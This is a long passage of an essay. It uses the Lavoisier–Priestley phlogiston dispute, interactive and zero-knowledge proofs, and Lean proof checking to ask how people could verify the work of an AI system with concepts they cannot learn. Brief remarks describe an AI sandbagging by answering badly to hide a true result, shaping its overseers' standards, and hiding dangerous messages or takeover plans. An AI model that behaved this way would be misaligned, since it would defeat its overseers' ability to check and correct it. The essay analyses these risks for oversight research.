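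Lavoisier's best evidence came from a calx of mercury that turns back into metal without charcoal. In *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, he reports that he heated one French ounce of it and collected 78 cubic inches (in French measure) of a gas in which candles burned with unusual brilliance. By his figures, the recovered mercury weighed about 9 percent less than the calx. When he added charcoal, he got 64 cubic inches of "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, which put out candles and killed animals in seconds. He concluded that the calx contained the purest part of the air and that charcoal had combined with this part to make fixed air. In the first version, read in 1775, he had identified the gas from the calx as common air in a purer state. He revised this in 1778, perhaps because of work by the English chemist Joseph Priestley.

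Priestley had studied the same gas and named it "dephlogisticated air". He never accepted Lavoisier's theory, but he accepted that metals gain weight when they become calces. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796), he grants that they take in something heavy and insists that they "likewise part with something". As evidence, he cites the strong smell of iron heated under a burning lens and the "inflammable air" (hydrogen) that appears when moisture is nearby.

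In his 1777 memoir on combustion, reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Lavoisier says that a burning body gains weight exactly in proportion to the air consumed. He instead concluded from this gain that chemists had no need to suppose the body was also losing part of its substance. But matching weights rule out only the loss of something with a noticeable weight. Lavoisier believed in a fluid "matter of fire", which he placed in the air rather than the fuel and later called caloric. Priestley pointed out that nobody had weighed heat or light either.

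Priestley also had an answer to the mercury experiment. He knew of another mercury calx that inflammable air or charcoal could fully restore to metal but heat alone could not. He inferred that mercury contains phlogiston and that the calx in Lavoisier's experiment had kept most of it.

When chemists passed steam over red-hot iron, they got inflammable air and a heavier black solid. Lavoisier's allies said the water had split: its oxygen had gone into the iron and its hydrogen had escaped. Priestley said the iron had lost phlogiston and absorbed water. He argued that if the solid were iron partly combined with oxygen, it should take up more oxygen and turn into red rust, but it never did.

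The French chemists also burned 15 grains of inflammable air with 85 grains of dephlogisticated air and got 100 grains of water. Priestley exploded the two gases in closed vessels and got an acid as well as water. He thought the water was already an ingredient of the gases. Chemists now attribute the acid to nitrogen left in his gases.

The two sides thus divided the same substances in different ways:

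| Substance | Priestley in 1796 | Lavoisier and his allies |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Phlogiston and a calx | A simple substance |
| Inflammable air (hydrogen) | Phlogiston and water | One of the two parts of water |
| Phlogisticated air (nitrogen) | Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air | A simple substance |
| Fixed air (carbon dioxide) | Inflammable and dephlogisticated air | Carbon and oxygen |
| Water | Not shown to be a compound | Hydrogen and oxygen |

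No single word can replace "phlogiston" throughout the middle column. In fixed air, it corresponds to carbon in Lavoisier's system, and Priestley suspected that "carbone" was only another name for phlogiston. In a metal, it corresponds only to the absence of oxygen.

### Where their standards differed

Priestley identified a substance by properties such as its colour, its smell, and whether it rusted or dissolved, and he took a change in those properties as the evidence that its nature had changed. Lavoisier relied mainly on weight. Priestley objected that hardly anyone could repeat the great French experiment on water, because it needed expensive apparatus that few could use, and that its result depended on too many corrections. Even after those corrections, 51 cubic inches of nitrogen remained unexplained. Lavoisier objected that Stahl's followers argued in a circle, saying that a body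 burned because it contained phlogiston and that they knew it contained phlogiston because it burned.

Lavoisier and Priestley could follow each other's reasoning. Lavoisier conceded that Stahl's phlogiston hypothesis explained burning very well, and he called his own theory more probable, not proven. Priestley had for a time accepted that water decomposes, and he could argue from his opponents' premises. By their figures, water contains nearly seven times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. He asked where all that oxygen goes if the hydrogen released when a metal dissolves in acid comes from water.

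Priestley's most troublesome objection concerned the black solid from the steam experiment. When heated with thoroughly dried charcoal, the solid gave off plenty of inflammable air. On Lavoisier's theory the solid contained only iron and oxygen, and neither it nor the charcoal contained water, so there was no source of hydrogen. A few years later the chemist William Cruickshank showed that the gas was carbon monoxide, not hydrogen. Priestley had counted both gases as inflammable air, so he could not see what was wrong with his objection. Lavoisier's followers did not yet distinguish the two gases either, so learning their system would not have given him the answer.

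### Was phlogiston abandoned too readily?

Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that the evidence did not compel chemists to give up phlogiston when Lavoisier's supporters did. He thinks the best rival was the version that Henry Cavendish published in 1784. Cavendish took inflammable air to be water combined with phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air to be water deprived of it. Write W for water, φ for phlogiston and B for the base of a metal, and leave quantities aside. Burning the two gases together is then

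(W + φ) + (W − φ) = 2W,

which is water, as in the French experiment. Turning a metal into a calx is

(B + φ) + (W − φ) = B + W.

Cavendish held that a calx is heavier than the metal because it contains water. He concluded that adding dephlogisticated air to a body amounts to removing its phlogiston and adding water, so it would be very difficult to tell the phlogiston theory from Lavoisier's by experiment. He kept phlogiston because he thought it explained all the phenomena at least as well.

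An experiment of Priestley's shows how this worked. In 1783 he heated a calx of lead in inflammable air and saw the gas disappear as the metal formed. He took this as proof that the calx was absorbing phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that oxygen from the calx must have joined the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had collected the gas over water, where a little more would be easy to miss. He repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water. But Cavendish's version also implies it, since

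(B + W) + (W + φ) = (B + φ) + 2W.

Priestley adopted that version and remained unconverted.

Two philosophers have tried to show that chemists nevertheless had decisive reasons to adopt the oxygen theory. Alan Musgrave argued that after 1783 defenders of the phlogiston theory only adjusted it to fit new findings, while the oxygen theory kept predicting them. Chang replies that the predictions Musgrave credits to Lavoisier also followed from Cavendish's phlogiston theory. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, and looked for one without success in 1777 and 1781–82 before deciding that water was a compound. Philip Kitcher emphasised the failure of Richard Kirwan, a leading defender of phlogiston. Kirwan claimed that calces contained water or fixed air, but other chemists could get no fixed air from calces free of carbon. Chang accepts that Kirwan's theory failed but says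 that Kitcher did not assess Cavendish's better one.

Chang also says that a fair comparison has to count Lavoisier's errors. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also believed that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it.

Chang lists 24 chemists and other scientists who resisted Lavoisier's theory or accepted only part of it. He presents them as dissenters after Lavoisier's 1789 textbook, but three of them had died by 1786, so the list somewhat overstates the later resistance. Even so, Chang makes a good case that informed people could reasonably disagree in the 1780s. His case that phlogiston would have had a future is weaker. He notes that few of Lavoisier's later critics wanted it back. In his view, chemists increasingly regarded substances as combinations of stable parts whose weights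 they could follow through a reaction, and phlogiston did not fit into such accounts. Kuhn described this kind of change in standards.

### What the two sides still shared

Kuhn's critics accused him of reducing the choice between theories to mob psychology. He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* by listing five values that scientists share across frameworks. A good theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and able to lead to new findings. But scientists can apply these values differently, and the values can conflict. Chemists agreed that Lavoisier's theory accounted for weights more accurately, but the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since it held that all metals share an ingredient. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered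 more.

*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses Samir Okasha's more radical objection. Suppose scientists rank the available theories from best to worst on each value. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting implies that, with three or more theories, no rule can always combine those rankings into one overall ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Kuhn thought the values left some room for judgment, but on this argument they would settle nothing. Scientists might avoid this result by using more information than rankings, such as how much more accurate one theory is than another.

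Readers can apply some of the shared values without knowing the new theory. *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I* (Best, 2015) translates an attack in which Lavoisier shows that French chemists had given phlogiston incompatible properties, including different weights. A reader could check this inconsistency without having heard of oxygen. Chang answers that disagreement among phlogiston's defenders does not refute any one of them, just as the existence of many churches does not refute a particular one.

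### Translating a framework and learning it

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, rejected the idea that people organise the same experience with rival sets of concepts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he took different schemes to be languages that nobody can translate into each other. But to treat someone's sounds as a language, an interpreter must work out what many of them mean, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If translation failed completely, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the sounds expressed a scheme. If it failed only in places, the interpreter and speaker would still have to agree about a great deal. Davidson also remarked that Kuhn explained superseded science to modern readers in modern language.

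Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about many things, such as candles, weights, and how to make the gases. In earlier work, Kitcher used this agreement to explain how people can translate Priestley without a single equivalent for each term. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described breathing "dephlogisticated air", but to nothing real when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, so a translator has to decide case by case. Critics object that Kitcher has no principled way to tell the two uses apart. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, instead compare whole systems of classification and find that much of the structure of the phlogiston theory survives in the oxygen theory.

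Kuhn agreed that people can understand an old framework but denied that they do it by translation. As a graduate student he had found Aristotle's physics absurd, until he realised that Aristotle's "motion" included growth and decay as well as change of place. He later explained that one cannot just add such words to one's own vocabulary, because the groups named by words for natural kinds cannot partly overlap. The Sun, for example, cannot be both a star and one of Ptolemy's planets. To understand Ptolemy, one has to learn his vocabulary as a separate language and keep the two apart, as a bilingual person does. Priestley was in this position when he wrote that chemists now had to learn Lavoisier's terms, even if they did not use them.

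People can learn and judge a framework that they could not have invented. Joseph Black studied Lavoisier's system and accepted it, Kirwan accepted it after writing a treatise against it, and Priestley learned it but rejected it. This history supports the premise that a judge may need new concepts, because someone with only Priestley's categories could not have stated the question that Cruickshank answered. But nothing in it suggests that these judges had to repeat Lavoisier's work, which took him from 1772 to 1789.

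### When the author is far more capable

All these chemists were roughly equals. They could repeat each other's experiments, and each side found real faults in the other. Kuhn's confidence that people can learn any framework also rests on frameworks that other people devised. An author far more capable than the learner might use concepts that the learner could never master. A review of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books describes this possibility for physics, comparing us to a dog that cannot understand calculus. Davidson's argument does not rule it out. As *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* points out, a child may be unable to grasp a truth that the child's own language can express. Likewise, a human judge might read every word of an AI system's theory and still not understand it.

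A capable author could also influence the standards. Chang describes how Lavoisier's group spread a new chemical vocabulary and founded a journal to promote its theory. The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg resented the vocabulary because he thought it forced chemists to choose before they knew enough. Kuhn's safeguard was the collective judgment of trained scientists. This would be much weaker if they had all learned the framework from the AI system whose work they were judging, because the system could have taught them to care about the values on which its theory does best.

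Yudkowsky comes closest to claiming incommensurability for AI when he says that an AI's thoughts consist of alien concepts, but he does not argue for it from the history of science. Kuhn and Davidson were writing about people, so applying their arguments to AI is an extrapolation. Hewitt and colleagues give a model's concept a new word. Their method follows Kuhn's later advice in practice, because the user learns how the model uses the word instead of looking for a human equivalent. The method could work only for concepts that people can learn.

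## Do interactive proofs show that checking needs no insight?

If an AI system relies on concepts that people cannot learn, its overseers will have to judge its work without those concepts. Computer scientists have worked out how much such a judge can verify when the claim can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

The claims that are easiest to check come with a certificate, which is material supplied with an answer that lets someone check it. Cook's two primes certify that their product has factors, and a filled grid certifies that a sudoku has a solution. Computer scientists call the time a task takes feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in feasible time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in feasible time. In these terms, the belief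 Leike cites from computer science is that NP is larger than P.

Many true claims have no known short proof. For example, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a very large sudoku has no solution.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced a kind of proof that takes the form of a conversation. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power. The verifier can choose its questions at random and accepts a small risk of error. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the two conditions such a proof must meet. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover, however powerful or dishonest, convinces the verifier with probability above 1/3. The verifier can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small by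 repeating the conversation and going with the majority result.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic just by showing the relabelling, but proving that they are not would require ruling out every relabelling, and for 30 points there are more than 10^32.

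Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe how a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, relabels its points at random, and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, and the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 answers right.

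Someone with no sense of taste could use the same method to test whether a friend can tell two wines apart. Twenty correct answers would show that the friend can detect some difference between the wines, but that difference might be temperature rather than taste. In the graph test, the random relabelling removes every clue except the graph's structure, so the prover can succeed reliably only if the claim is true.

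The verifier needs to understand what a graph and a relabelling are, and why a lying prover can only guess. They don't need to know whether the prover is using exhaustive search or a concept that no mathematician has.

Goldreich and colleagues note that interactive proofs can establish only the "yes" answers of NP unless the verifier tosses coins. Keeping the tosses secret is less important, since other researchers have shown that any proof with secret coin tosses has a counterpart in which the prover sees them all.

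### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is a protocol of this second kind. It comes from Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, and lets a verifier confirm a sum that is far too long to add up. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates it with the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 12 over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. There are only eight values (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4), so anyone can add them up. With 100 variables, there would be about 10^30 values. Suppose all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, so only 101 different numbers exist.

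1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up g over the four settings of the other two variables, and sends the result, 8x³ + 2x + 1. The verifier works out its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 11, and checks that they add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x₁, say 2. The polynomial's value there is 69. The prover now has to defend the claim that, with x₁ fixed at 2, the four remaining values of g add up to 69.
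3. The prover does the same for x₂ and sends 34 + x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier picks 3, where the value is 37.
4. For x₃ the prover sends 16 + 5x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add up to 37. The verifier picks 6, where the value is 46.
5. The verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6) directly, gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, and accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum with half as many terms, until only one value of g is left to check.

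Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The correct first polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 8x³ + 3x + 1, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. But when the verifier picks 2, the false polynomial gives 71 instead of 69, so the prover has to defend another false sum.

| Round | Honest polynomial | False polynomial | Random number | Honest value | False value |
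|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + x | 34 + 3x | 3 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 5x | 16 + 11x | 6 | 46 | 82 |

The false polynomials pass the check in every round, but at the end the verifier calculates g(2, 3, 6), gets 46 rather than 82, and rejects the claim.

The prover would have escaped if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round. Both polynomials have the value 1 there, so the prover could have continued honestly. Such lucky numbers are rare, because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If F is the number of possible values, a lie therefore disappears in any one round with probability at most d/F. Over v rounds, one for each variable, the chance of a successful cheat is at most

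v · d / F.

Here that is 3 × 3 / 101, or about 9 percent. Practical systems use at least 2^128 possible values, which would bring it below one in 10^37.

Thaler points out that, apart from the claimed sum, the verifier needs only an upper limit on the degree of the polynomial g in each variable and a way to find the value of g at one random point. The verifier can carry out every check before the one that uses this value without knowing which polynomial the claim is about.

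### What IP = PSPACE says

Sum-check also applies to logic, because logical formulas can be turned into polynomials. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "y and z" becomes yz, "y or z" becomes y + z − yz, and "not y" becomes 1 − y. The formula "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which equals 1 when x is 1 and y is 0, and equals 0 for the other three settings. Adding up the polynomial's values over all settings therefore counts the settings that make the formula true. The rules of a sudoku, together with its given numbers, can be written as such a formula. A prover can then show that a huge sudoku has no solution by proving that the sum is 0, provided that the prime used for the arithmetic is large enough that a nonzero count can't wrap around to 0.

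Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. His theorem is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. It also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a feasible verifier. According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, results from 1987 had suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than ordinary ones. Lund and colleagues announced their result on 13 December 1989, and Shamir announced his on 26 December.

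Deciding who wins a board game is in PSPACE when the rules limit the number of moves, because a computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. So a prover could in principle convince someone that White can force a win from a particular chess position, even if that person knows only the rules. They would need none of the concepts that Schut and colleagues tried to teach to grandmasters.

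### Proofs that teach nothing

The verifier need not gain any of the prover's insight during the conversation. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

The clearest example is in Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*. Suppose the prover knows a route through a large graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes can be very hard to find. The prover shuffles the points and puts their names in locked boxes. Another set of boxes, one for each pair of points, contains a 1 if a line joins the pair and a 0 if not. The verifier then tosses a coin to choose one of two requests:

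- The prover opens all the boxes, and the verifier checks that they describe the right graph.
- The prover opens only the boxes for the pairs along the route, and the verifier checks that they form a closed loop through all the points and that each contains a 1.

A prover who knows no route can prepare for one request but not both, so they pass k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k. The verifier learns nothing about the route, because they could have made up the response to either request without help. The first response is a shuffled copy of a graph they already have, and the second is a loop through points whose names stay locked away. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes.

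Blum shows that this also works for any theorem with a formal proof in an agreed logical system, if the prover states a limit on the proof's length. The verifier ends up almost certain that the theorem is true and that the prover has a proof. If Mochizuki had a complete formal proof of the abc conjecture, he could in principle convince Scholze without explaining Hodge theaters. Blum's method cannot help with the present dispute, because nobody has such a proof.

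Goldreich and colleagues prove that, if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, and report that others have extended this result to every claim with an interactive proof. Sum-check is not zero-knowledge by itself, but designers can make it so by combining it with cryptographic commitments, which serve the same purpose as Blum's boxes (ZKProof, 2020).

For these claims, the second premise of the argument about new concepts is false. A judge can become nearly certain without understanding the concepts behind the work, and in the zero-knowledge case they could not learn those concepts from the proof even if they tried.

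Checking still requires some insight into the protocol. Somebody has to understand why a lying prover is likely to fail, which for sum-check means knowing how often two different polynomials can agree. People can learn this once and use it to judge any number of claims, whatever concepts the prover used.

### What the theorems assume

The two parties have to fix an exact statement before they start. Someone still has to judge whether that statement captures what matters, as with the imagined proof that a refrigerator is the best one for its owner.

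Ordinary sum-check requires exact results, but computers usually round theirs. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues present a version that proves a sum is approximately equal to the claimed value. It is better at catching large errors than small ones. This makes the protocol more suitable for numerical work, but the verifier still has to know exactly which sum they want to check.

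The statement also has to be in a language that both parties share. The prover can still introduce any number of new concepts within a formal proof, because the rules require a definition of each in terms already available. The difficulty arises when new concepts appear in the theorem itself. A verifier might become certain that every Hodge theater has some property and have no idea whether that is important or trivial. How well people can formally state what they mean is a separate problem.

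Finally, the prover has to be able to give the proof and has to cooperate. The guarantee against false claims holds for every prover, but only an honest prover is guaranteed to convince the verifier of a true claim. A system could therefore hide a true result by answering badly, and the verifier would learn only that the proof had failed.

Even a willing prover may need an impossible amount of computing power. In the protocol for counting the true settings of a formula, the prover's work roughly doubles with each extra variable. According to MIT, Shamir's general protocol takes 2^(S log S) steps or more for a computation that uses S units of memory. For S = 100 that is about 2^664, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. AlphaZero plays better than any person, but it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so it does not establish for certain who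 wins and could not have proved to a novice that its positions were winning. Other superhuman systems may also have excellent judgment but no proof that they are right.

### Doubly efficient proofs

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented a protocol that keeps the prover's work manageable. Earlier work had imagined the prover as the wizard Merlin, so they called theirs "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. An interactive proof is doubly efficient if the prover's work is at most some fixed power of the work needed to run the computation, and the verifier does much less work than running the computation would take.

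Their protocol treats the computation as a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The prover first states the output. Sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below, and continues layer by layer down to the input, which the verifier can read directly. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input, plus the number of layers times a power of the logarithm of the number of operations. For a trillion operations, that logarithm is only about 40. The verifier saves less work when most steps have to happen one after another, because the network then has many more layers.

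Thaler writes that straightforward versions of the early protocols would have taken a prover trillions of years, even on short computations. He considers general-purpose systems practical for some uses after about a decade of improvements, although proving still takes a lot of computation.

Doubly efficient proofs largely remove the third condition but leave the first in place. They establish that a particular program, run on a particular input, gave a particular output. An overseer could use one to confirm that a neural network produced a certain recommendation, but not to judge whether the recommendation was good. But if the program is a proof checker and the input is a formal proof, a doubly efficient proof confirms that the theorem holds.

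Many practical systems also offer a weaker guarantee. According to ZKProof, there is strong evidence that interactive proofs cannot in general be much shorter than the certificates they replace. To get very short proofs, designers use "arguments", in which a convincing proof of a false claim may exist but would take an unrealistic amount of computing to find. It is reasonable to assume that today's provers can't find one, but less safe to assume this of a system that may be better at breaking codes than the people who designed them.

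### Wentworth's halting program

Wentworth objects to using P and NP as an analogy for oversight. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. So if P and NP differ, this shows only that verification is easier than generation for some problems chosen because they are easy to verify.

He then gives an example in which producing something is easy but checking it is hard. A program halts if it eventually stops. It is easy to write one that halts, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program H existed, someone could write another program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about it. Single cases can be hard too. For example, a program could search for an odd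 number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would halt, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

Christiano replied that the example compares making one clear case with deciding every case, including the borderline ones. His analogy was making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He could easily make a twelve-inch pile, but judging one of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a definition of "tall", so he would just ask whoever brought it to make it taller. Similarly, if he asks for a program that halts and cannot tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back.

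Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Wentworth's producer had offered no support for the claim that the program halts. If a program does halt, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because the verifier can run the program for that many steps and confirm that it stops. If this takes too long, a short proof may work instead. MIT's notes describe a cryptographic way to certify that a program finished within T steps, and the verifier can check the certificate in far less time than T.

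Wentworth answered that the danger is an adversary who looks for work that seems clear to the verifier but isn't. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure, and that peer review is easier than writing papers only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, he said, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either.

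He granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to search all of the code for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But, like Leike, he expected people to confirm flaws easily once other AI systems had found them. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

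Wentworth replied that such examples could be common without anyone noticing, because they would also be hard to verify as examples. Christiano proposed looking for less extreme ones, which take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, one can also settle the question by carrying out the attack. He had looked at some entries from a competition to write malicious code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Another participant objected that confirming each reported flaw does not establish that none remain, and Christiano did not answer this.

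Wentworth's example shows that no single procedure can judge every possible piece of work, and that we can't infer from P versus NP how much real work is easy to judge. Christiano's reply shows that a person who delegates work doesn't need such a procedure, as long as clear solutions exist and the worker can find them. Clear solutions always exist for programs that halt. But when work rests on new concepts, an overseer who sends back everything unclear might reject all the best work.

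The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a more technical correction, that P and NP classify questions rather than ways of proving the answers. Wentworth fixes one way of presenting a solution, the bare program, and shows that verifying can then be harder than generating. Kosoy argues that verifying cannot be harder if the proof system can be chosen freely. Suppose some method always finds a proof if there is one and otherwise reports failure. The prover can then send an empty message, and the verifier can run the method themselves, which takes no more computation than generating the proof. If P and NP differ, some questions also have a proof system that makes verifying feasible even though no feasible method generates the answers.

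The first part of this is little help to an overseer. Running the method again means redoing the work, as the argument about new concepts predicts, and the overseer can do that only if they have the method. Her argument also doesn't cover deciding whether programs halt, since no method settles every case.

An overseer would most like to check claims such as that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message, or that it is not the first half of a strategy to take over the world. Another comment under the post compares the first claim to problems of determining whether something is absent, which may have no short certificate, and says that checking the second might be more like a problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs exist for both classes, but to use them an overseer would need an exact definition of a dangerous message and a model of the world in which to state the claim about the takeover.

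## Does a machine-checked proof make understanding unnecessary in mathematics?

Both parties need an exact statement before an interactive proof can begin, and mathematics has more exact statements than any other subject. AI systems have recently produced a lot of mathematics that people struggle to follow. Anyone can confirm some of it by calculation, without a protocol or a proof.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite computer programs and an automatic test keeps the versions that score best. One of its discoveries was a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications, four for each number in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices divided into 2×2 blocks.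 It requires seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of numbers from one matrix with a weighted sum from the other, and each number in the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 results. To check the scheme, a computer multiplies everything out and compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. The check takes a moment and doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the weights.

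The calculation doesn't show whether the scheme is an advance, though. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that also needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. It relies on ab = ba, which is true for numbers but generally false for matrices, so it doesn't work on a large matrix cut into blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme does, and a reader has to know why that matters to see why the scheme is an advance.

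### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no calculation of this kind can confirm them. With a proof assistant, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. Many mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

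In Lean, a proof is an object that has to fit the statement it proves. For example, the proof that every even number has an even square is a procedure that takes any n = 2k and returns 2k², whose double is n² because n² = 4k². People can build proofs with any help, even from unreliable search programs or AI systems, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows from a short list of fixed rules.

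Someone who relies on the result therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author. Experts can read the kernel, and programmers have written independent ones, so a bug in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another. The reader also has to accept the axioms. Mathlib uses three standard ones, and Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder for an unproved step.

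The reader still has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, because no program can confirm that they mean what the reader thinks they mean. But, as with an interactive proof, the reader can ignore every concept that appears only inside the proof. In the argument about new concepts, this reduces L to the effort of learning the concepts in the statement.

### Why somebody still has to read the statement

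In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 if 2 and 3 are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and any number divided by zero is 0. Lean requires every operation to return a value for every input of the right kind, and −1 is not a natural number. Neither convention leads to a contradiction. The theorem that (a / b) × b = a, for example, includes the condition that b is not zero.

But the conventions change what a formula means. For example, one can prove in Lean that some natural numbers a and b satisfy (a − b) + b ≠ a, because (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. A small oversight can also change the meaning. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2". This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system asked to settle this statement could return a one-line disproof, and the kernel would accept it.

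The opposite mistake is to assume something impossible. If a theorem assumes a nonzero real number x for which 1/x = 0, any conclusion follows, because no such x exists. A dishonest author could also redefine Lean's notation to make a weak claim look strong. A careful judge therefore writes the statement and lets the prover supply only the proof.

### Scholze asks for a check of his own theorem

In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was part of a new framework that uses the methods of algebra to study analysis, the mathematics of limits, and Scholze wrote that it might be his most important so far. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and doubted that anyone else had dared to look at the details. Although he had helped invent the concepts it used, he still had some small doubts about whether it was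 correct.

A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, which Scholze had called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. By June 2021 they had checked the part that worried him most, and they finished in July 2022. They found only minor slips. To help readers judge the definitions, they also proved simple facts that should hold if the definitions were right.

Scholze said he had learned "what actually makes the proof work". When he issued the challenge, he didn't understand why he had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system. The formalisers had to work through a lot of convex geometry to prove a standard lemma, which showed him that the proof turns a non-convex problem about the reals into a convex one about the integers. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the proof's most difficult ingredients.

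So the machine check brought understanding as well as certainty, but people gained that understanding by spending eighteen months breaking the argument into small steps. If an AI system does the same work overnight, people lose most of those chances to learn.

### Erdős problems and the wrong question

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. This was useful. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini similarly found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that had settled problem 1089 without anyone noticing.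 But a perfect Lean proof of all ten results would not have shown that the solutions were new.

A month later Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, a system the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, and within hours it returned a proof that Lean accepted. The problem starts with some whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from a single list of all the powers of the starting numbers, with each entry used at most once.

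The answer is easy if the list includes d⁰ = 1 for each d. With the powers arranged in increasing order, a known criterion guarantees that one can make every whole number if no entry exceeds the total of the earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry M, the powers of each d that are less than M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Across all the d's, these powers add up to at least M − 1, so the criterion holds.

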